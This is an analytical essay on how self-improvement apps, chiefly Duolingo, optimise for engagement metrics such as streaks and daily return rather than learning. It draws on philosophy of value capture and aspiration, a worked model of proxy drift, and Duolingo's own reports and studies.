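# Engagement metrics and users' aspirations in self-improvement apps and AI companions

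## What self-improvement apps promise and what they measure

Self-improvement apps are consumer programs meant to help people make gradual personal changes, such as learning a language, getting fit or becoming calmer. Duolingo teaches languages in short lessons, Fitbit sells wristbands that count steps, and Headspace and Calm offer guided meditation. Developers now make similar promises about chatbots, including AI companions, which they design for a continuing personal relationship with the user. Many of these products are free to start and make money later from subscriptions or advertising, so their companies closely track whether people come back. It is much harder to find out whether people also become fluent, fit or calm.

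Jeannette Cooperman's *Our Gamified Lives* (2026) describes how what an app promises a learner can differ from what it measures. She took up Duolingo because she wanted to speak Spanish. Although she loathes competition, she was soon coming home tired and hurrying through a lesson before midnight to protect her streak, the displayed count of consecutive days on which she had practised. It took her months to notice that she was tense and racing through her answers. She moved to a rival app, Babbel, which let her pause and review, but it also had a streak counter, which she could not remove. She writes that she never wanted a streak, but that her first feeling when Duolingo once saved hers was relief.

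Tim Clare (2026), in *The Score by C Thi Nguyen review*, describes a worse experience with Japanese. In a passage that Cooperman quotes, he spends an entire holiday repeating one thirty-second lesson on his phone, ignoring his family and learning nothing. Both writers tell these stories because they have been reading about the dangers of scores, so the stories are weak evidence about learners in general. But they illustrate the worry about gamification, the use of game elements such as streaks, points and leaderboards outside games. For a while, both writers put those elements ahead of learning the language.

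### Why firms tune on return visits

Engagement means measured use of a product: visits, minutes, messages, sessions. Retention is the share of users who are still using the product after a given number of days. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 300 of them open it on 31 March, its thirty-day retention is 30 per cent. Daily active users, or DAU, is the number of people who use the product on a given day. DAU can go up because more people are staying or because an advertising campaign has just brought in a crowd of newcomers, most of whom will be gone in a week, so it makes sense to read the two figures together. (Duolingo has developed finer measures of daily return of its own.)

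A company can test whether a change to its app works by running an A/B test, which randomly gives different users different versions of the app. Half of the new users might see a cheerful animation after each lesson and the other half a plain screen. Since chance alone decides who sees what, any difference in return rates too large to be luck comes from the animation. This method is much stronger than asking designers what they think. But it only detects effects on outcomes that somebody records, and the most readily available outcome is whether people came back.

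Return is a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. A company knows by tomorrow how many of today's users returned, and measuring this costs almost nothing because the servers already log every visit. Return is also closely tied to revenue, because people who have stopped opening an app see no advertisements in it and have little reason to renew a subscription.

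Fluency is harder to measure than engagement. Somebody has to test the learner's Spanish, ideally at the start and again after some months, and this costs more than collecting server logs. Learners who quit tend to miss the second test, so if people quit a course because it isn't working for them, its results look better than they should. A single animation would also have a tiny effect on anybody's Spanish, so a company would have to test an enormous number of learners to detect it. Calm is probably even harder to measure, since the obvious method is to ask people how they feel.

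Retention is still worth measuring, because nobody learns Spanish from an app they deleted in the first week. Someone who has given up on three evening classes may well learn more from a mediocre course she sticks with than from a good one she quits.

C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah whose book *The Score* came out in January 2026, uses the phrase "the gap" in Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026) for the difference between what is important and what is easy for bureaucracies to track. Screen time is one of his examples. 99% Invisible's *The Score* reports that his own weekly total once shot up because he was reading two translations of Kant on his iPad. The total did not distinguish that reading from any other use of the device.

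In *Objectivity Laundering*, a book excerpt, Nguyen describes when large-scale data collection is likely to work. The quality being measured should stay the same across contexts, and a mechanical procedure should be able to count it without anyone deciding what is valuable. Completed lessons easily meet these conditions, but fluency does not, because judging it takes a skilled listener and how much Spanish is enough depends on whether someone wants to order lunch in Seville or read Borges. Nguyen says people often get around this difficulty by replacing the complicated quality with a simple one and forgetting they have done so. For example, a student in one of his lectures offered weight loss as an objective measure of getting healthy. Weight is objective, but the choice to use it as a measure of health is not, and Nguyen asked the class when they had started to think that health meant weight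 loss.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People who aim at the measure find ways to raise it without advancing the goal it used to track.

### Aspirations are harder to serve than preferences

Companies commonly infer what people want from what they do. Someone who orders a taxi to the airport knows what a good outcome would be and can tell within the hour whether she got it, so if she uses the same firm next time, that is decent evidence that it served her well. Someone who sets out to become a Spanish speaker or a calmer person is in a different position, because she cannot yet see part of what she is after.

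Agnes Callard (2018) describes that position in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*. For her, aspiration is the work a person does to acquire a value that she does not yet have and only partly understands. She contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to suit values they already hold. A woman who joins a gym because she wants to be healthier is cultivating herself, because she already values health and knows that exercise serves it, even if she does not enjoy exercise yet.

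Aspiration looks paradoxical, and Callard takes the paradox from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows rationally from the values I already have, nothing really new has come about, since my earlier self already contained the later one. If it has no rational connection to them, it may be new, but it is something that happened to me and I can't take credit for it. Callard responds by reversing the usual order of authority between the two selves. The aspirant looks up to her future self, tries to understand her, and measures her present efforts by that self's standards, rather than deciding what that self should be like. Her present desires still cause her actions, so there is no backward causation, but whether those desires were good ones to act on depends on a standard she cannot fully apply until later.

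Someone who aspires to a new value acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons. These have a proximate face, which appeals to the person she is now, and a distal face, which she will see properly only once she has become the person she aspires to be. Callard's main illustration is a music student, and Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells it with two students who both want a good grade in music appreciation. Brad would be content with the grade alone, but Jane would reject any way of getting it that didn't also bring her closer to loving music, even though for now she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony.

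Jane's example is the best argument for gamified learning. A streak, like the chocolate, would supply what an aspirant lacks, a small reward today for work whose point she can't yet feel. Her example also suggests testing whether a learner would still want the points if they stopped leading to Spanish. Retention figures can't show this, because Brad and Jane might keep identical streaks even if only one of them would.

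Aspirants are also poor judges of their own progress. Krista Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, imagines trying to become a person who likes yoga and wondering whether she is relaxed or only telling herself that she is. She thinks this confusion is worst in the early stages, and that friends looking on may be no better placed to judge. If Thomason is right, a user who gives a meditation app five stars after her first week may be sincere, but she is not yet in a position to know how well it is going.

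Aspirations are also supposed to end. Asked in Miller's Book Review's *Philosophy Not Working for You?* in what sense aspiration perpetuates itself, Callard replied, "It's self-ending. It aims towards completion." In retention figures, a learner who becomes fluent and deletes the app looks the same as one who gave up.

Katsafanas doubts that any of this calls for a special kind of reason. He points out that most action rests on a partial grasp of one's goals, and that ordinary theories of action can explain this. He used to detest running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge. As he kept at it, running got easier, he noticed pleasures in it that he had missed before, and eventually he loved it. He had ordinary reasons to run at each stage, though their balance shifted. He also observes that Callard's aspirants can learn from the example of people who already value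 what they are trying to value.

He may well be right, but it makes little difference to how we judge apps. In his account too, the early runner could not have described what he would later get out of running, and a record of what he enjoyed in the first month would have been a bad guide to what was worth offering him. The more important limit of Callard's account is that many app users are not aspirants. Someone who wants to learn fifty phrases for a holiday knows what she wants and can check whether she has learned them.

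It is also legitimate for an aspirant to need help. Callard stresses that parents, teachers and lovers have large effects on what people come to value, though they assist the aspirant's own work and cannot replace it. In the Miller's Book Review interview, she adds that aspirants need friends, but that friends can also lead them astray. Because an aspirant has to rely on someone else's sense of where she is going, the helper's aims matter.

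### Value capture and the objection that people choose it

A streak gives people trying to improve themselves a measure they badly want, one that shows from day one whether they are getting anywhere. Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) offers a theory of what can go wrong when they accept that measure. In his definition of value capture, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified or quantified one, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that area of life. The paper is mostly about institutions and their rankings, but in a later spoken definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), being put near a technology is enough.

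The paper opens with a story about a relative of Nguyen's who toured Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always available, while dinner had no comparable measure. He thinks this kind of clarity is a pleasure in itself, as it is in games, where for once people know exactly what they are supposed to do and how well they have done it.

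Nguyen's account of value capture also includes people who are still working out what they care about and adopt a ready-made value as a shortcut. Aspirants are in roughly this position, which suggests that people who come to an app with the vaguest and most ambitious hopes have the fewest settled values to weigh against its metrics.

Nguyen also distinguishes wholesale capture from what he calls application capture. In wholesale capture, people come to describe their values differently. For example, they went into a career for joy and now say they are in it for the money. In application capture, people describe their values as before but use a metric to judge whether they are living up to them. An academic still says she cares about truth but judges each of her papers by its citations. A learner could likewise say in every survey that she wants to speak Spanish, but count Tuesday as a good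 day because her streak reached 200. Questionnaires about goals would not detect this kind of capture.

Nguyen himself raises the obvious objection, in a strong form, that people choose to be captured. They buy Fitbits and use Duolingo because they know that points and levels will get them to do things they would otherwise put off. They hope for capture, with some understanding of how it works, and often seem to get what they wanted from it. If a step counter helps someone overcome weakness of will, she has gained some control over her life, and it's odd to describe that as a loss.

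The first part of his reply is that much of what the objection defends was never capture. He imagines wanting to be healthy in a sense that includes feeling good in his body and losing the clumsy, broken feeling that comes from too much time on a laptop. He picks step counts as a rule of thumb because the full idea is too hard to act on in the rush of a day. After a few months he steps back and asks whether he is happier and whether his body is working better. Depending on the answers, he keeps the Fitbit, drops it or adds other goals. Throughout, he uses the metric as a tool and judges it by his own richer idea of health.

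Nguyen argues that consent does not help people who choose a metric and then do not step back from it, because the trouble lies in what they have consented to. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he holds that people find good values by living under them for a while and treating boredom or absorption as evidence about the fit. He was miserable when he climbed rocks to advance up the standard difficulty scale. He changed the goal to climbing elegant routes with as much control as he could, and came home restored. A metric that has to work for millions of people can't be adjusted to each person in this way. He compares adopting one to accepting a software licence, because users can agree only to the whole package and have no say over how a Fitbit counts a step. He does not conclude that capture is always wrong. It gives people motivation and ease but values that fit them less well, and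 he thinks they see the gains more clearly than the loss.

The unsigned essay *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?* takes the objection further. It argues that the user did reflect when she bought and set up the Fitbit, much as a person might decide once and for all what to have for breakfast. The essay then adds two conditions, that she adopted the metric willingly and that she occasionally checks whether her original reasons still hold. The second condition brings the essay close to Nguyen's own account of controlled use, though they still disagree about how often people check.

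The evidence on how often capture happens is thin. Nguyen reports that many people have told him they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that larger goal, but he heard this in conversations, not through a survey. The detailed research he relies on concerns university rankings, development indices and bureaucracies. That research makes a good case that capture happens, but it doesn't show what share of Duolingo's learners it affects, and Cooperman, for one, did step back and leave.

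### When the product changes and when the person does

The best-documented case in Nguyen's paper comes from a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, law schools had different missions, some academic, some corporate, some devoted to serving poor communities nearby, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. Once the rankings appeared, schools that put effort into missions the formula didn't count dropped in rank and promptly lost donations and applicants. Most schools reorganised themselves around the formula. Nguyen notes that their administrators need not have changed their minds about anything, since they were responding to pressure. Some applicants also had practical reasons to care about rank, because employers did, but most seemed to care about it directly and to assume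 that the point was to get into the "best" school.

Apps can produce both proxy drift and value capture. In proxy drift, a product moves away from its stated goal as its makers tune it to a proxy for that goal. Goodhart's law describes this well enough. Value capture is a change in what the user wants. *Is "Value Capture" a Convincing Objection to Gamification?* reports that Nguyen, in earlier work, regarded value capture as the more insidious of the two, because people who are merely responding to a bad incentive still know what they wanted.

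Drift can happen without capture. A language app might get easier with every update, so that its users learn less Spanish even though they want to learn it as much as ever. Capture can also happen without drift. Nguyen's climbing, described in Prospect's interview, is an example. No company had tuned the difficulty grades to keep him climbing, but he wanted to reach the next grade, and he climbed worse the more desperately he wanted it.

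Drift and capture call for different evidence and different remedies. Researchers can find drift by comparing what successive versions of a product teach. To find capture, they can look at what people do when the metric and the goal conflict, as when a learner has a Spanish-speaking friend to dinner but must do a lesson that evening to keep a streak. A company can correct drift by tuning the product on a better metric. If Nguyen is right, that will not fix capture, because any metric standard enough to serve everybody will fit each person's values badly.

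They can also reinforce each other. A learner who returns to keep her streak will return whether or not the lessons are good, so her visits stop being evidence of the lessons' quality. A company that optimizes for return visits then has even less chance of noticing that the teaching has gotten worse.

### An invented example: how hard should a lesson be?

A small model shows how drift can happen without anyone intending it. Its numbers are made up and don't represent any real app.

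Suppose a share *h* of each lesson, from 0 to 1, is hard, and only the hard part teaches anything, so a learner gains *h* units per session. Hard lessons are also tiring, so the chance that she returns after each session is 0.95 − 0.20*h*². An app with no hard material still loses 5 per cent of its learners after each session because people get busy, while an app with only hard material loses 25 per cent.

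When the chance of leaving is the same after every session, the expected number of sessions is one divided by that chance, or 1/(0.05 + 0.20*h*²). Multiplying by *h* gives the expected total learning.

| Hard share of each lesson (*h*) | Chance of returning | Expected sessions | Expected learning (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 93.75% | 16 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 94.8% | about 19 | about 1.9 |
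| 0 | 95% | 20 | 0 |

A hypothetical team starts with the all-hard version and tests easier ones against it. Making only half the material hard raises the return rate from 75 to 90 per cent. Learners stay for ten sessions instead of four, so they end up knowing more. The team was right to make the change. If it had paid for a proper language test at this stage, it would have found that retention and learning rose together.

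Learning peaks at *h* = 0.5, where the two terms in 0.05 + 0.20*h*² are equal, but this peak isn't visible in the retention figures. The next cut, to 0.25, also wins its A/B test, though learners now take sixteen sessions to learn what the original version taught in four. Further cuts keep winning. The last one, from 0.1 to 0, raises the return rate by 0.2 percentage points and eliminates all remaining learning. By the usual rule of thumb, a test would need about 200,000 users in each group to detect such a small gain reliably, which a large consumer app can manage.

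The learner's values never change in this example, so it shows only drift. Now suppose the app adds a streak, and it works as its defenders hope, holding the return rate at 95 per cent however hard the lessons are. The all-hard version then gives twenty sessions and twenty units, four times the best result in the table, which is a real argument for streaks. But because the return rate is now the same at every level of difficulty, a team that looks only at retention has no reason to choose hard lessons over empty ones.

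The weakest assumption is that learners never react to their lack of progress. If they left when they noticed they were learning nothing, the return rate would fall as *h* approached zero, and tuning on retention would stop short of the bottom row. How far short depends on how quickly they notice. A man learning Spanish to talk to his in-laws will notice when he next talks to them, but someone whose only evidence is the app's points and streak could continue for much longer.

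## Duolingo: how daily return became the target

Duolingo's managers have described in unusual detail how they came to tune the app for daily return. The app launched in 2012 and earned nothing until about 2017. Luis von Ahn, the company's co-founder and chief executive, told the podcast Acquired that his engineers therefore had only two things to work on, teaching better and keeping users. At launch, 13 per cent of new users came back the next day, and by 2017, as he remembers it, about half did. Growth then slowed, and by mid-2018 the number of daily active users (DAU) was rising by a single-digit percentage a year, which was worrying for a start-up whose investors were waiting for revenue.

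In *How Duolingo reignited user growth*, Jorge Mazal writes that he joined as head of product in late 2017 and saw that the top mobile games kept their players far better than Duolingo kept its learners. His team was hooked on Gardenscapes, a puzzle game that limits the number of moves per level, so they gave learners a limited number of chances to answer correctly before they had to restart the lesson. The feature took a couple of months to build and had no effect on retention or daily active users, and the team soon fell out and broke up. Mazal later decided that he had copied the wrong thing, because a move in Gardenscapes is a strategic choice, while a language learner mostly knows the answer or doesn't, so the limit was only a nuisance. He does not mention whether the learners who had to restart lessons learned more.

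A referral scheme modelled on Uber's did little better. It raised the number of new users by only 3 per cent, because the reward was a free month of the paid version, which the keenest learners already had.

### The growth model

After these failures, Mazal wanted to know where daily users came from. He had worked at Zynga, which made the game FarmVille, and at MyFitnessPal. Both companies measured weekly return rates separately for different groups of users. Duolingo's version works by the day and puts everyone who has ever used the app into exactly one of seven states.

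| State | Active today? | Earlier activity |
|---|---|---|
| New | Yes | None |
| Current | Yes | Active in the past week |
| Reactivated | Yes | Active in the past month, but not the past week |
| Resurrected | Yes | Last active 30 or more days ago |
| At-risk weekly | No | Active in the past week |
| At-risk monthly | No | Active in the past month, but not the past week |
| Dormant | No | Inactive for about a month or longer |

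The first four states add up to DAU. The company measures the share of people in each state who move to each other state the next day. If 1,000 people open the app for the first time on Monday and 400 return on Tuesday, the new user retention rate is 40 per cent, and those 400 are now current users. The other 600 are at-risk weekly users. If they stay away, they become at-risk monthly users after a week and dormant after a month. In a 2023 post, Duolingo describes this as a Markov model, in which a person's chance of moving to another state depends only on their current state.

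The current user retention rate, or CURR, is the share of today's current users who come back tomorrow. Other flows feed the same state, so that roughly:

current users today = CURR × yesterday's current users + the returning shares of yesterday's new, reactivated, resurrected and at-risk weekly users

Mazal's team used several years of data to simulate how each rate in the model affected DAU. In each simulation, they repeatedly raised one rate by 2 per cent and held the others constant. Mazal says they raised it every quarter for three simulated years, while the company's post describes monthly increases. In both accounts, raising CURR had by far the largest effect on DAU. In Mazal's figures, the effect was five times that of the next most influential rate, the rate at which people who had recently missed a day came back.

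CURR has this effect because a current user who returns remains a current user, with the same chance of returning the next day. If CURR is 84 per cent, the average unbroken run as a current user is 1/0.16, or about 6.3 days. Raising CURR by 2 per cent, to 85.7 per cent, lengthens the run to about 7 days, a gain of 12 per cent. By contrast, raising the new user retention rate helps only once per person.

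When the team reviewed its old A/B tests, it found that the current user retention rate (CURR) had not moved in years. The company had run most of its growth experiments on new users. Duolingo then set up a Retention Team with CURR as its main target and stopped prioritizing new-user retention.

The model was well suited to finding ways to raise DAU, but its states record only when people were active, so someone who repeats a lesson she mastered last year counts the same as someone who spends an hour studying the subjunctive.

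Over four years CURR rose by 21 per cent, the share of current users lost each day fell by more than 40 per cent, and DAU grew to 4.5 times its starting level. Mazal credits the growth to the retention work together with other successful bets, including international expansion, social features and a run of viral videos on TikTok. His figures suggest that those other bets mattered a great deal. They imply that CURR went from roughly 66 to 79 per cent, which lengthens the average run by about two thirds. With everything else unchanged, DAU would have risen by about two thirds as well, so most of the 4.5-fold growth needs another explanation, though some of it may be new users whom the retained ones recruited. (A rate of 66 per cent rising by 2 per cent a month would also pass 100 per cent in under two years, so Mazal is probably right that the simulation used quarters.)

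### Leaderboards and notifications

The Retention Team's first success was a leaderboard. Duolingo already had one where learners competed with friends, but many people's friends had stopped using the app. Mazal had learned at Zynga that players care more about rivals who play about as much as they do. The new leaderboard enrolled everyone by default, grouped learners into weekly contests and promoted the winners to higher leagues. Time spent learning rose by 17 per cent, and the number of people spending at least an hour a day on the app, five days a week, tripled. Next-day and seven-day retention also improved by statistically significant amounts. These gains were large, but they were all in engagement. The contest also ranks people by points, which they can earn faster in some lessons than in others.

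The team worked on notifications next. It could change their timing, wording and pictures as much as it liked, but needed the chief executive's approval to send more of them. Von Ahn had taken this rule from a story told by the founder of Groupon, which emailed people a daily deal. Groupon had limited itself to one email a day until a product manager persuaded the founder to test two. Two did better than one, three did better than two, and the company kept adding emails until people stopped responding at all. Each test measured the short-term gain correctly, but people who unsubscribe during a test stay unsubscribed after it ends.

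A bandit algorithm helps to choose the wording. It repeatedly picks among options without knowing in advance how well each will work, mostly choosing those that have done well so far and occasionally trying others. Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles described Duolingo's version at the KDD data-mining conference in 2020. Its options are message templates, and it counts a success when the learner practises after getting the message. It also lowers the scores of templates the learner has seen recently, because a message loses its effect with repetition, and lets those scores recover over time. According to Mazal, the algorithm and many A/B tests together produced dozens of small and medium-sized wins, which added up to substantial gains in DAU year after year.

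When a system scores messages by whether people return, the score doesn't show whether a message worked through encouragement or guilt. Duolingo found this out by accident when it decided to stop sending notifications to anyone who had been away for five days. It thought it would be polite to tell them, so its last message said the reminders didn't seem to be working and would stop for now. Many people came back. Von Ahn told Acquired that they felt the app was giving up on them, and he compared the effect to being guilt-tripped by your mother. He also said Duolingo can send more notifications than other apps because people think learning is good for them.

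### Making the streak easier to keep

A product manager on Mazal's team noticed that learners who reached a ten-day streak were much less likely to drop out. Mazal admits that much of this was selection, since keen learners are more likely both to reach ten days and to stay. But the finding led the team to work on the streak, and a late-night warning to people about to lose theirs was an immediate success.

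Jackson Shuttleworth, who led the retention team after this early work, gives the fullest account in *Behind the product* (Lenny's Newsletter, 2024). His team had run more than 600 experiments on the streak in four years and dropped about half of the changes it tested. More than 9 million users had streaks of a year or longer, and he considered the streak the company's most effective way to raise daily active users.

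Originally, a learner kept her streak by meeting a daily goal she set herself. Duolingo awards experience points for lessons, and she might aim for 10 points a day or 50. If she aimed for 50 and earned 40, she lost her streak, even though she had done several lessons. Around the time Shuttleworth joined, the company tested a simpler rule under which one lesson a day kept the streak, whatever the goal. The risk was that people would care less about a streak no longer tied to their goals. Shuttleworth saw no sign of that, and DAU rose a great deal.

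The old rule was harsh on people who had set their goals too high, so the change probably kept some of them learning. But a 200-day streak, which used to show that a learner had met her own goal on 200 days, now showed only that she had finished a lesson on each of them. Her streak would look the same even if she had gone from aiming for an hour a day to aiming for three minutes.

The team then eased the requirement further in a test, letting a single exercise extend the streak. DAU did not move. The only additional users whose streaks were extended were those who answered a question or two and left, and Shuttleworth calls them the least engaged users imaginable. The team dropped the idea. Retention figures alone gave the company enough reason not to make the task easier, as they would in the invented example above if learners left once the lessons became too empty.

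Much of the other work concerned the first week. Each extra day on a streak makes a learner more likely to return, but the gains flatten out after day seven. Shuttleworth attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. Showing people an eight-word explanation of how streaks work when they started one added on the order of 10,000 daily users. Changing a button from "continue" to "commit to my goal" also produced a large gain. People stayed longer when they could decline a suggested streak goal, and recommending the harder goal in advance made retention worse, apparently because choosing for themselves made people more committed.

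One of these successes, a message shown to people starting a streak, is harder to defend. As Shuttleworth recalls it, the message told them they were seven times more likely to finish the course if they reached 30 days. This may well have been true of past users, but it has the flaw Mazal saw in the ten-day figure. People who reach 30 days were keener to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show how much reaching 30 days would help a new learner.

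Streak freezes, which preserve a streak through a missed day, showed the trade-offs between metrics. Letting learners hold two or three freezes instead of one lowered CURR, because it gave people permission to miss a day, but more of them returned afterwards and DAU rose. Three freezes were no better than two, because people who took three days off were more likely to never come back. Duolingo began giving two freezes to anyone starting a streak, while trying not to teach people on long streaks to skip days. It also turns the streak gold for learners who go several days without using a freeze. Learners who lose a streak can earn it back by doing extra lessons soon afterwards, which was better for retention than charging for repairs.

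Shuttleworth worries that all this makes the streak less meaningful. He could almost always raise engagement by making a streak easier to keep, but at some point people would decide that it meant nothing, and he doubts that the company could undo the damage. One of his colleagues guards the streak's "sanctity". This restraint protects the streak's power to bring people back, which is different from its accuracy as a record of learning.

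Duolingo used to let learners choose when to be reminded to practise. It now sends the reminder 23 and a half hours after their last session, because the time they practised yesterday predicts when they will practise today better than their own plans do. Past behaviour is a sensible basis for timing a reminder, but it would be a bad basis for setting the goal itself, because someone who aspires to speak Spanish may not yet act like someone who speaks it.

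Shuttleworth also gives a reason for streaks that is unrelated to DAU. Getting good at a language takes thousands of hours, and nobody can feel a day's progress. The app can't credibly tell a learner that she knows 0.01 per cent more Spanish, but it can show that her streak has grown by a day. However, the streak grows by the same amount regardless of how much she learned that day.

### Von Ahn's defence

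Von Ahn doesn't accept that a focus on engagement comes at the expense of teaching. He argues that motivation is by far the hardest part of learning alone. Books can already teach almost any subject, including quantum physics, but very few people have the stamina to learn that way. When he and his co-founder built their first courses, each was supposed to learn the other's language in 30-minute lessons. Every morning they asked each other whether they had done them, and they hadn't, because the lessons were boring. They cut the lessons to about three minutes and began adding rewards.

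He makes the argument most fully in Masters of Scale's *Duolingo's battle for learning in an AI world*. An English speaker needs about 500 hours to learn Spanish, he says, so putting in the time matters most. He compares choosing a teaching method to choosing between a treadmill and an elliptical trainer, which makes some difference, but much less than whether you use the machine every day. Duolingo can't frustrate its learners as much as a classroom teacher can, because they can switch to Instagram with one click, while students can't easily walk out of a class. He concedes that "we probably are teaching a little less" as a result, but believes the extra time learners spend more than makes up for it.

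The best evidence for von Ahn's case is the people who would otherwise learn nothing. He told Acquired that about 80 per cent of Duolingo's users in the United States were not learning a language before they started using the app, and that the figure for Britain is similar. When users quit, they most often say that they are spending more time on social media, so a harder course might lose more of them to TikTok. Von Ahn adds that even self-described serious learners do more when the app is more fun.

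Von Ahn is also wary of following A/B tests blindly. He and a handful of other leaders review every proposed change, and they refuse to run some tests because the results would be too tempting. When a product manager wanted to know what would happen if a full-screen advertisement appeared whenever someone opened the app, they decided not to test it. When a test shows a trade-off between active users and revenue, they generally choose active users. Shuttleworth says that showing points accumulating during a lesson improved engagement, but the company removed the display because it distracted from learning. He adds that the company's views have since changed and that something similar might now be acceptable. Von Ahn admits that his product managers have gradually persuaded him to accept things he would have refused five years earlier.

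His central claim is right, since nobody can teach a learner who isn't there, but it doesn't settle how much teaching the company should give up to keep people coming back. "A little less" could describe either of two changes in the invented example above. Making half of each lesson easy raised total learning and the next cut in teaching lowered it, though both raised retention.

His own numbers also fit poorly with daily return as the target. Five hundred hours is 10,000 three-minute lessons. A learner who does the one lesson a day that the streak requires would need 27 years, whereas someone who practises for half an hour a day would need less than three. If hours matter most, the natural measure would be time spent on useful practice, but CURR counts three minutes the same as thirty. Von Ahn could reply that a three-minute habit often grows into a longer one. Learning time rose after Duolingo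 introduced leaderboards, which suggests that it can get people to practise for longer, but leaderboards are a separate feature from the streak.

### The 2026 strategy

For several years Duolingo also worked hard on revenue. In 2025 it replaced its system of hearts, which free users lost when they made mistakes, with energy, which they use up by doing exercises. In StatementDog's *Duolingo Inc (DUOL) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript and summary of the company's results call, management reports that energy raised daily active users, revenue and time spent, although some very active free users objected to the limit on practice. None of these three figures measures learning.

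DAU growth still slowed throughout 2025. In a February 2026 letter to shareholders, attached to Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), von Ahn wrote that the company had increased its income per user mainly by adding small amounts of friction, such as more advertisements and more prompts to subscribe. He believed this was partly why growth had slowed. The company would now put "teaching better and user growth" first, and would give up more than $50 million in bookings, its term for payments received, to make the free app less irritating. It expected bookings to grow by about 11 per cent in 2026, instead of the nearly 20 per cent it could have achieved. It also planned more speaking practice for everyone, more advanced lessons, and wider access to its AI conversation partner.

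This sacrificed short-term income, which supports von Ahn's claim to put users ahead of revenue. But the strategy's medium-term goal is 100 million daily users in 2028. He set no goal for what those users should be able to say or understand, although he promised courses advanced enough for learners to get an office job in the language.

User growth recovered quickly. Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026) reported 58.7 million daily users and a record CURR of 84 per cent. In June the company had let people restore their longest streak by completing three lessons, and 15.4 million did so, including nearly 8 million who had no active streak. The offer was effective at bringing people back, but the restored streaks no longer counted consecutive days of practice.

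By the third quarter Duolingo had 64.9 million daily active users, 29 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). Some were studying mathematics, music or chess rather than languages, and chess alone had reached 10 million daily users. Sanders (2026), in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that the company was running hundreds of A/B tests a week and had run about 90 per cent more in the latest month than a year before. Von Ahn said the tests had mainly improved retention. He also promised not to add friction for free users as the company turned back towards making money.

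Employees now have a direct financial interest in DAU. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the company set aside $11.4 million in the third quarter for a company-wide bonus that depends on user growth in the fourth. According to Longport's *DUOL (Trans)*, a set of notes on the previous quarter's call, the bonus is due if fourth-quarter DAU is at least 25 per cent higher than a year earlier. Management expects growth close to the third quarter's 29 per cent, so staff will probably get the bonus. Better teaching helps them earn it only if it also attracts or retains users.

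### What Duolingo reports about learning

Duolingo says it runs experiments to improve learning outcomes as well as retention and revenue, and its letters to shareholders discuss teaching, at greatest length in *Shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026). According to that letter, users of the AI conversation partner were speaking more than twice as many words on average as a year earlier. The company had published 20,500 course units in the quarter, compared with 7,100 a quarter in 2025, and its nine most popular languages now had material up to B2, an upper-intermediate level on the European scale. These figures measure how much people practise and how much material is available to them, but not how many learners reach B2 or how long it takes them.

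The same letter describes a new test that learners must pass at the end of each unit before they can move on. Von Ahn expects it to show the company how well each unit teaches, but he gives no results from it. The test is also an obstacle that a team interested only in retention would have little reason to add.

Duolingo does study learning. Von Ahn told Masters of Scale that its studies show the product getting better every year, and that it is about as effective as a classroom. But in its first two shareholder letters after the change of strategy, Duolingo reported daily active users to the nearest hundred thousand and gave no score for what learners know.

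## Duolingo: what learners gain and how points distort practice

Duolingo says that "most people aren't learning just to earn XP" (experience points). Its main evidence that they also learn a language comes from people who finished its beginner courses. In *Evaluating the reading and listening outcomes of beginning-level Duolingo courses*, Jiang, Rollinson and colleagues (2021) tested 225 of these learners in the United States. They were studying Spanish or French, had started with little or no knowledge of the language, and used Duolingo as their only learning tool. On a standard American scale, they averaged Intermediate Low in reading and Novice High, one level lower, in listening. These scores are about the same as those of university students at the end of their fourth semester of language study. The researchers did not test speaking or writing.

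Jiang is Duolingo's lead learning scientist, and Duolingo announced that its learners had reached this level in less than half the time college students needed. In *A Review of Duolingo's In-House Research Reports*, Charlie Taylor (2022), a schoolteacher in Taiwan, doubts that the two groups are comparable. Taylor reports that Duolingo contacted 8,367 people who had finished its Spanish course. Only 813 replied, 499 of those were eligible, and 195 started the test, about 2 per cent of the people contacted. The invitation offered them a certificate of their level, which presumably appealed most to people who thought they had done well. Nine in ten of the Duolingo group had a degree, and half had a graduate degree. Most of the comparison students were undergraduates at three universities that require students to take a language, and at two of them a C− average was enough.

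Taylor also notes that the company excluded people who took classes or used other apps, but not people who read Spanish novels or talked to Spanish-speaking colleagues. Still, Taylor credits the researchers with using outside tests and publishing the figures a critic needs.

A better comparison group would make the classroom claim more credible, but the study would still leave out most of Duolingo's learners. Suppose 10,000 people start a course and 300 finish it with passable Spanish. The average score of those 300 is the same whether the other 9,700 learned a lot before they left or nothing. People who find Spanish easy are also more likely to keep going, so finishing is partly a result of learning well. Someone who keeps her streak with one short lesson a day may never finish the course, so a study of finishers could leave her out.

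The company's later research on English has the same limit. In *The Effectiveness of Duolingo English Courses in Developing Reading and Listening Proficiency*, learners scored a step higher than the courses aim for, but the result covers only those who had completed the elementary material.

### Learners who have not finished

Drop-out was already a problem in the first study Duolingo commissioned, in 2012. Vesselinov and Grego, who wrote it, estimated that 34 hours on the app covered a first college semester of Spanish. But Stephen Krashen, an emeritus professor at the University of Southern California, notes that only 90 of the 156 volunteers completed the 30 hours of study, and a quarter did eight hours or less.

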